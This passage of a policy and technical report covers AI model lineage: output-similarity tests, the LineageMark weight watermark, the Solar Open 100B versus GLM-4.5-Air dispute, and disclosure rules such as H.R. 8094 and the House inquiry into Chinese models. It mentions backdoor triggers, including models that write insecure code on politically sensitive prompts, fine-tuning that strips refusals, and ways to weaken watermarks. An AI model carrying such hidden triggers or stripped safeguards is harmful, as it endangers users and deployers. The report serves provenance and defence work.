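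Suppose a suspect model agrees with Alder-Chat on 71% of 1,000 prompts, while ten control models agree with Alder-Chat on 52% to 60%. This gap is evidence of shared ancestry only if the controls are suitable. If the prompts are in Norwegian and all ten controls were trained mainly on English, any model competent in Norwegian might agree with Alder-Chat more often than the controls do. Fair controls would be unrelated models of similar size and quality that are also competent in Norwegian.

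Even a convincing result doesn't show which model came first, and the two could be siblings. A model trained on Alder-Chat's answers might also agree with it unusually often without containing any of its weights. To build trees with this measure, Ogawa and colleagues had to supply the root themselves, and at best 62.0% of the parents in the resulting trees were correct.

PhyloLM, a 2025 method by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, uses a technique that biologists use to draw evolutionary trees. It measures how similar models' outputs are and joins the most similar models first. Biologists usually compare living species, none of which descends from another, so every species sits at the tip of a branch. PhyloLM also places every model at a tip, so it can group Alder-Chat with Alder-Shop but can't show one as the parent of the other.

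Text comparisons are therefore an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. They are also often the only test an outsider can run on a commercial product until the provider agrees to an inspection or a court orders one.

### Letting each contributor leave a mark

Recovery would be easier if developers hid a *watermark*, a identifying pattern, in a model's weights. Unlike a signed record, a watermark is copied along with the weights. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes that every contributor in a chain add one.

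Each contributor has a secret key, which selects groups of weights and assigns a plus or minus sign to each weight. Every group stores one bit. To read it, the contributor adds up the weights w with their signs φ:

z = Σ φᵢwᵢ.

A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, with the signs +, +, − and −. Multiplying each weight by its sign and adding the results gives −0.4, so the group stores a 0. To store a 1 with a safety margin of 0.5, the total has to rise by 0.9, which takes a change of 0.225 to each weight in the direction of its sign. Real groups contain many more weights, so each weight changes very little. Later training would have to push the whole group in one direction to flip the bit, and the method stores each bit in several places.

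Zhang and colleagues put a model through three rounds of full fine-tuning and added a new watermark after each round. At the end, they could still read all four watermarks, including the original developer's, without error. In another test, they read 12 contributors' watermarks from one model. They tested only small models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, from Meta's older OPT family.

A claim succeeds if at least 75% of the bits match, or 24 of the usual 32. When the researchers tried wrong keys, one claim in 200 succeeded. Guessing would match 24 or more bits about 0.35% of the time, so one success is in line with chance. A longer watermark would make these false matches extremely rare, and the method also handled 512 bits without error.

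Quantizing the model to 4 bits left more than 90% of each watermark readable. Randomly deleting 60% of the weights reduced the worst-affected watermark to 84%, and fine-tuning at 2,000 times the usual learning rate reduced a watermark to 78%. All of these watermarks would still pass the 75% test, but a thief who combined several of these attacks might get a watermark below that threshold.

The trials with wrong keys don't test an easier way to cheat. A false claimant could invent a key, use it to read 32 bits from the model, and then declare those bits to be the watermark, which would give a perfect match. To prevent this, each contributor should record a hash of the key and the intended bits in a public log before releasing the model.

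With that precaution, a watermark can show which model descends from which, unlike most similarity tests. A model that contains Brevik's watermark must have taken weights from a version that Brevik had already marked. This doesn't prove that Brevik did the important work, since a thief can also add a watermark to a stolen model. The method also can't help with models that nobody marked, which include nearly all those published so far.

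### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how a similarity score can mislead. The AI company Upstage had released Solar Open 100B, a language model with 102 billion weights. According to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*, Upstage said it had built the model from scratch, and the model was the first result of a science ministry project to develop independent Korean AI.

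On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly argued that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was more damaging because, according to Digital Today, the first evaluation of the five teams in the ministry's project was due that month and would eliminate one of them.

Ko's evidence came from the models' *normalization layers*, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Each layer has a short list of scaling factors, 4,096 in these two models. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' factors, while Sionic AI's later write-up gives the figure as 0.99. Such a high similarity between lists of this length seems to suggest copying.

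It isn't, because scaling factors are nearly all positive. They start at or near 1, and in most models they stay positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever their details. If the factors in each list vary around their average by a fraction r, and the variations are unrelated, the expected cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + r²).

This is 0.99 when r = 0.1 and 0.95 when r = 0.23, so two unrelated models can have a very high score.

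The remedy is to subtract each list's average before comparing the lists. This gives the ordinary correlation coefficient and uses the same idea as Thakur and Khoury's subtraction of the diagonal. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* did this and added the comparisons that the original accusation lacked.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
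| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's Phi, which nobody had accused of copying, is more similar to each of the two models than they are to each other. Comparing layers at different depths gave an average cosine similarity of 0.94, against 0.95 for matching layers. In a real derivative, the matching layers should stand out. Sionic AI also ruled out that INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen its normalization layers, because fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the factors in the first three layers, though only slightly.

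So the accuser's own company concluded that the original evidence didn't show descent. Digital Today reported that many people in the AI community had already found the argument unpersuasive, and that Kevin Ko, a researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, had posted that Solar did not derive from GLM-4.5-Air.

The new analysis doesn't prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch, and Sionic AI doesn't claim it does. The factors it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and reordering the network's channels would also push the correlation towards zero. Sionic AI recommends methods that use more of the weights or the model's internal activity.

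Upstage responded by holding an on-site verification meeting in Seoul with its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon. The best evidence for a company in this position is its training record. A model that starts from random weights spreads its first predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 200,000 tokens, its initial loss is about ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2, while a fine-tune of a working model normally starts much lower. However, a loss log is easy to forge, and a copied model with a new vocabulary might also start high.

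Saved checkpoints are much harder to fake, because an examiner can run each one and check its performance against the log. The examiner can also compare the earliest checkpoint with GLM-4.5-Air. If Solar had started from GLM, the resemblance would be strongest in that checkpoint, before further training had moved the weights away from GLM's.

### When a match justifies an accusation

Error rates that look low in a paper can be far too high for a search. Suppose Corrin Labs scans 10,000 models for descendants of Alder-Base, and that ten exist. A method that detects 97% of true links and wrongly accepts 2% of false ones would find nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 200 unrelated models. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. Corrin could use the scan to choose which models to examine, but it shouldn't publish the list of flagged models.

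The number of controls also limits the strength of a result. If a suspect is just another unrelated model, the chance that it scores higher than all n controls is 1/(n + 1). Thakur and Khoury compared seven independent models with Llama-2, so the chance is 1 in 8, which is weak evidence by normal statistical standards. But this calculation ignores the size of the gap, and a score of 0.995 is hard to explain by chance when the highest control scored 0.0004. The independence test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives an exact probability.

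An accuser also has to consider innocent explanations. Two models with matching weights may both descend from a third, public one. The developer may have a private licence, as Cursor apparently did for Kimi K2.5. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is "not a legal determination".

| Finding | What else could explain it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| High raw similarity of normalization layers | Almost any two models have it | Nothing |
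| Unusually frequent agreement on the next token | Similar data, distillation, a shared ancestor | Asking to inspect the weights |
| A parent named by MoTHer or TRACE-Edge | A reversed arrow, a missing model, a merge | Testing that pair directly |
| A centred match across most layers, far above suitable controls | A shared ancestor, a private licence | Stating that the two models share weights |
| The same match, plus dated checkpoints that show which came first | A private licence | Stating that one descends from the other |
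| A watermark whose key and bits were logged in advance | A private licence | Stating that the model contains weights from the marked version |

None of these findings is enough for an accusation of theft, which also requires evidence that the developer had no right to use the weights.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because heavy retraining, distillation or deliberate disguise can hide a real link. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a link when the model's developer had a reason to hide its origin. If Corrin compares the weights and finds no link to Alder-Norsk, it should still try the backdoor phrase on Alder-Norsk before telling its users that they are safe.

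## Should lineage disclosure be required, and to whom?

If everyone who built on Alder-Base had to disclose it, Corrin Labs would not have to scan 10,000 models for its descendants. A disclosure rule could also cover what tests of the weights can't find, such as Brevik AI's use of Quill's replies. But the rule could expose business secrets, and its benefit would depend on who could read the records.

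### Four possible readers

| Who gets the record | What they learn | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The parent of every model covered, including rivals' models | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise outsiders can only test the product |
| Customers | What is in the product they bought | Customers who have the file; those who use an API mostly can't |
| A regulator, in confidence | The whole chain, including private checkpoints and teacher models | The regulator, if it can demand weights and training logs |
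| Investigators, after an incident | Whatever the companies kept | The investigators, if the evidence still exists |

**The public.** Only public disclosure would solve Corrin's problem, because Corrin doesn't know whom to ask. But rivals and attackers could read the records too. Cursor tested several base models before choosing Kimi K2.5, and disclosing its choice would have given competitors the result without the testing. An attacker who knows Parcel Desk's ancestry knows which models to practise jailbreaks on. Secrecy may not last long anyway, since Fynn identified Composer 2's parent within hours.

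In April 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that generative AI applications must display the name and filing number of the registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users can therefore see which model an app runs on, but not necessarily which model that one was built from. The notice doesn't mention fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tuned a registered model and filed the result as a new one could presumably display the new number without naming the parent.

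**Customers.** Tillwise could tell Kestrel Shoes what Alder-Shop descends from without telling its own competitors. Kestrel would learn less if Brevik had made Tillwise promise to keep Alder-Chat's parent secret. If every contract in the chain had such a clause, each company would know only its own supplier's model, and nobody could trace a fault back to Alder-Base. A contract that requires disclosure should also let the customer pass the record to its own customers.

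The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), a bipartisan bill in Congress, combines confidential disclosure to a regulator with public disclosure. Its sponsors unveiled it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *The Bill That Tests Washington's AI Patience* explains that the bill would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers must file with the agency and what they must publish.

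Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* describes a rule that would require companies building on someone else's model to link to the base model's disclosure, and to make their own disclosure once they had changed the model significantly. The link would in effect be a one-step lineage record.

However, the bill covers a model only if it has over 10 million users or downloads a month, or if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Alder-Base took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/140 of that. Unless Alder-Base passed the user or download threshold, Corrin would not have to disclose anything, and Halden University would have no disclosure to link to. The bill might not cover Composer 2 either. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, it would have needed about 130 trillion tokens of training text for Composer 2 to reach 10²⁶ operations. The bill also exempts fully open-source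 models, and Legisletter expects debate over which models count. Many popular base models have public weights but undisclosed training data, so they may not qualify.

A regulator could have outside auditors check filings. Cybersecurity Dive reports on another House bill that would have large developers hire licensed outside auditors and give them access to company materials. The auditors would check compliance with safety frameworks and report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A similar auditor could compare a model's weights with those of its declared parent and publish only whether the lineage record was accurate.

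**Investigators.** Disclosing records only after an incident reveals the least, but it comes too late to prevent the first loss. Under such a rule, Kestrel might have no right to see Tillwise's records when Corrin announces the backdoor in Alder-Base, because nobody has yet used it to steal from Kestrel. The rule should therefore also apply when someone finds a serious fault in a possible ancestor. It should also require companies to keep records, since they can't disclose what they have deleted.

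### Trade secrets and sealed records

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, says that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the lineage field and have suppliers mark missing information as a "known unknown". Buyers would then at least know about the gap and could ask for a lower price or more testing.

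Lineage records would be better with separate labels for "unknown" and "withheld". If Tillwise doesn't know who trained Alder-Chat's parent, asking again won't help. If it knows and won't tell, Kestrel can offer a confidentiality agreement or buy from someone else.

A company can also commit to a record without revealing it. On launch day, Cursor could have published

h = SHA-256(r ‖ record),

where r is a long random number and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. If an investigator later needed the record, Cursor would hand over both r and the record, and the investigator could recompute h to confirm that Cursor hadn't changed either since launch. The random number is there because a model has few plausible parents. If the record contained only the parent's name, a rival could hash the names of the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database and see which one matched.

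This protects the secret and prevents Cursor from rewriting the record after an accident. It doesn't show that the record was true in the first place, or help a customer who wants to know about the parent model before buying.

### The House inquiry into Chinese models

On 29 April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, announced letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, about their use of Chinese models. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes from both letters. The letter to Anysphere was about Composer 2 and the suspicion that Moonshot AI had distilled American models without permission. In the letter to Airbnb, the chairmen objected to the company's public explanation that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because the model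 was "fast and cheap".

The chairmen softened their tone over the summer. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models, such as lower costs and easier customization. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

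Their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) attributes it to the two chairmen, so it is best read as their position, not the whole House's. Its first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is "hard to track". In the foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen explain that someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without revealing where it came from. They don't have to buy anything from the original developer, so there may be no invoice or contract to find.

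Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details of what the companies told the committees:

- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on the servers of US-based providers. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in ways it considered "non-trivial", meaning that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months.
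- Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

In the part of the report that it read, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

These answers suggest that a company's use of Chinese models is much harder to track from outside than from inside. Congress had no way to count DoorDash's models itself and had to ask the company. DoorDash's count is probably incomplete, because its $5,000 cut-off may leave out many cheaper uses, which can still involve sensitive data. The chairmen also cite a 41% Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model site over the past year. Downloads are weaker evidence of use, because automated software makes many of them and one download can serve millions of customers or none.

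The chairmen make 12 recommendations, some of them under the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials among the 12, and both fit that heading. Neither would be binding until Congress or an agency acted on it.

A provenance standard would also have to define descent. Under Cisco's definition, a model trained only on text generated by Qwen is not a descendant of Qwen. If Congress adopted that definition, an American company could train a model entirely on Qwen's answers and truthfully report that the model has no Chinese ancestor.

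### Excluding models by country

According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen would go beyond disclosure by barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. American companies may otherwise use Chinese models, as a July CNBC report quoted on Slashdot pointed out.

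A ban is much harder to apply to the descendants of a Chinese model than to an app called DeepSeek. An American company sells Composer 2 and did most of the computing to build it, but the model started from Chinese weights. A ban based on ancestry would exclude it, but one based on the seller's country would not. The same is true of the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built from Qwen weights. According to Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, the lesson of Cisco's August 2026 research is that country labels can hide a model's dependencies and inherited risks.

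The obvious objection to such bans is that buyers should judge a model by its tested behaviour, not its country of origin. The chairmen answer that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, a problem that an evaluator using only neutral programming tasks would have missed.

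That example is a good reason to consider a model's origin when choosing tests, but a weaker reason for a ban, because anyone can test for a trigger once someone has found it. The example also doesn't distinguish Chinese developers from other developers whom a buyer has reason to distrust, since a hidden trigger can come from a volunteer in any country.

The chairmen also raise a different danger, citing an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming, but the attackers who would do it won't obey a rule about federal contracts. Cheap fine-tuning also weakens the refusals of American open-weight models.

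Airbnb's case shows why a model's use matters as well as its ancestry. In April, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could give the Chinese government data they collected from Airbnb. If Airbnb runs the weights on American servers that Alibaba can't access, Alibaba isn't collecting that data. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour, which would do more harm in a model that controls a power grid than in one that summarizes complaints about holiday flats. The July letter's "tailored safeguards", with much stricter testing for the power grid, are easier to defend than a ban on every model with a Chinese ancestor.

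Smalley quotes Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who doubts that companies will take such care unprompted. He expects them to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The chairmen partly agree, and they also want the government to support cheap American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

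### When a rule rewards false records

Bans also make lineage records less reliable, because a developer that would lose a contract by naming a Chinese parent has a reason to lie. Today, a developer that leaves out a parent is usually short of time, according to the survey by Ajibode and colleagues.

Suppose a contract is worth V to a company whose model has a forbidden ancestor. If it tells the truth, it gets nothing. If it lies, it keeps V unless someone finds out, which happens with probability q, and then it loses the contract and pays a penalty P. Lying pays on average whenever

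(1 − q)V > qP.

To make lying unprofitable on average, the penalty has to be more than nine times the value of the contract if the chance of detection is 10%, but only slightly more than the contract's value if the chance is 50%. Spot checks of the weights could therefore deter lying as much as very large fines. They are particularly useful against undisclosed merges and fine-tunes, which leave traces, but they won't catch an undisclosed teacher model.

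If a rule required only disclosure, companies would be less tempted to falsify the record, because naming the parent model wouldn't automatically lose them a sale. Customers may still draw their own conclusions from the record, and some suppliers will expect them to. A government that wants honest records should avoid letting a single entry decide a contract, except where the risk is high enough to justify paying for proper checks.

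Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule with records that are true but useless. "Derived from open-weight models" would be accurate for Composer 2, but a customer would learn nothing useful from it. Requiring the parent model's exact identifier and hash would make this kind of evasion harder, and a false hash is better evidence of dishonesty than a vague sentence.

### Purchasing conditions or a law?

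Governments and large companies can make lineage records a condition of purchase without waiting for a general law. Friedman and Leiserson call this the demand side. They use "supply side" for agreement on what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) must contain, so that developers know what to collect and software companies know what to build. The G7's list of elements is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson consider some of the elements too open-ended to serve as a minimum.

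They argue that expert standards and buyer demands each fail without the other. Work on a standard that nobody is asking for can drag on as an academic exercise. If buyers make demands before a standard exists, Tillwise may have to send the same facts to ten customers in ten formats. Suppliers who expect this are more likely to fight the requirement than to help improve it.

Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers begin by requiring suppliers to know what is in their own products. A contractor would keep an inventory of models, datasets and software without necessarily handing it over. It would use the inventory to answer two kinds of question:

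- Does a newly discovered fault affect the product?
- Does the product contain a particular component, or anything from a particular source?

Both the inventory and the questions have precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to list the components in their custom software. A 2022 US law restricts federal contractors' use of chips from three Chinese companies, and contractors must certify that they comply. DoorDash's answers to the committees were an informal version of this certification.

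This approach is weak because the buyer has only the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson think laws against false claims and breach of contract can help if the requirements are clear, but they admit that vague requirements combined with self-certification may not motivate companies to collect the data. They therefore treat self-certification as a first stage, after which suppliers would give customers the AIBOM itself. Their model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the AIBOM's minimum contents, after consulting a working group from industry, academia and civil society. New contracts would have to require an AIBOM within 180 days after that, so the process could take about two years.

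Bynum (2026), an Oregon representative, proposed a faster version for the US Defense Department in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the annual defence bill in June. The department couldn't sign, renew or extend a contract that involves AI until the contractor had submitted a machine-readable bill of materials. The contractor would also have to deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. It would have to include each model's origin, lineage and hash (an "integrity reference"), and what any AI agents can read, write and execute. That would cover Parcel Desk's power to pay refunds, which the G7's list leaves out.

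The amendment's lists of basic model and dataset fields closely match those in Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation, with eight model fields and twelve dataset fields appearing in both in the same order. But Friedman and Leiserson wanted an official only to "consider" those fields, and they advised against fixing them in law because the technology changes quickly. The amendment would fix them in law, which gives contractors certainty sooner. But it doesn't define "model lineage", so one contractor could name the immediate parent and another the whole chain, including teacher models.

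The department would also hold many trade secrets and information about which weaknesses its systems might share. To protect this information, the amendment calls for guidance on strict access controls, digital signatures and secure sharing.

Purchasing rules can be changed faster than laws. In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause on safeguarding data in AI systems and asked for comments by 3 August (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). Buyers can also set stricter terms for riskier uses and ask for a model's weights to check a supplier's answers.

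But the Pentagon can refuse a contract, while Kestrel, a shoe shop that downloaded its model for free, has no such leverage. Ordinary buyers seem unlikely to push for disclosure, since few of the model users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues listed hidden upstream models among their main worries. A law can also protect Kestrel's customers and set one format for everyone, so it is probably the better tool in the long run for basic information such as a model's immediate parent. Detailed demands, such as the origin of every dataset, suit contracts better until people have learned which details are useful.

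### Small developers and volunteers

A full bill of materials would be a heavy burden for a two-person company. Some of the work would also fall to people outside the contract. If a defence contractor wanted to use Alder-Shop-Q4, it would need the lineage from mossbank, who isn't paid and may not answer emails. The contractor would probably choose a model from a large supplier with a compliance department instead. A rule meant to make the open-model ecosystem more transparent could therefore push buyers away from it.

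Exempting small developers solves this but leaves gaps in the chain. Tillwise can't report all of Alder-Shop's ancestors if Brevik was exempt from naming its own. A better solution is to ask very little of everyone. Someone who has just downloaded the file can name the immediate parent and its hash in a minute, and software can do it automatically. Developers who didn't know the parent could enter "unknown" without penalty. Larger companies could then do the expensive work of assembling the chain and testing it.

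Volunteers may also object to giving their names. Some have good reasons, such as an employer who disapproves or a government that punishes certain kinds of work. Others may stop publishing. But anonymity has also helped attackers. Friedman and Leiserson mention a software supply-chain attack that investigators traced to one open-source contributor, who is still anonymous.

How much a name matters depends on what the volunteer did. Mossbank only quantized a model, and Kestrel can check the work by repeating it, so a pseudonym and a signature should be enough. If mossbank had trained the model on private data, nobody could easily repeat the work, and a cautious buyer would want to know who did it. The hosting site could verify mossbank's identity and keep it confidential unless an investigator had legal grounds to ask. The public record would still show the parent and the change, the information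 someone needs to search for a faulty ancestor.
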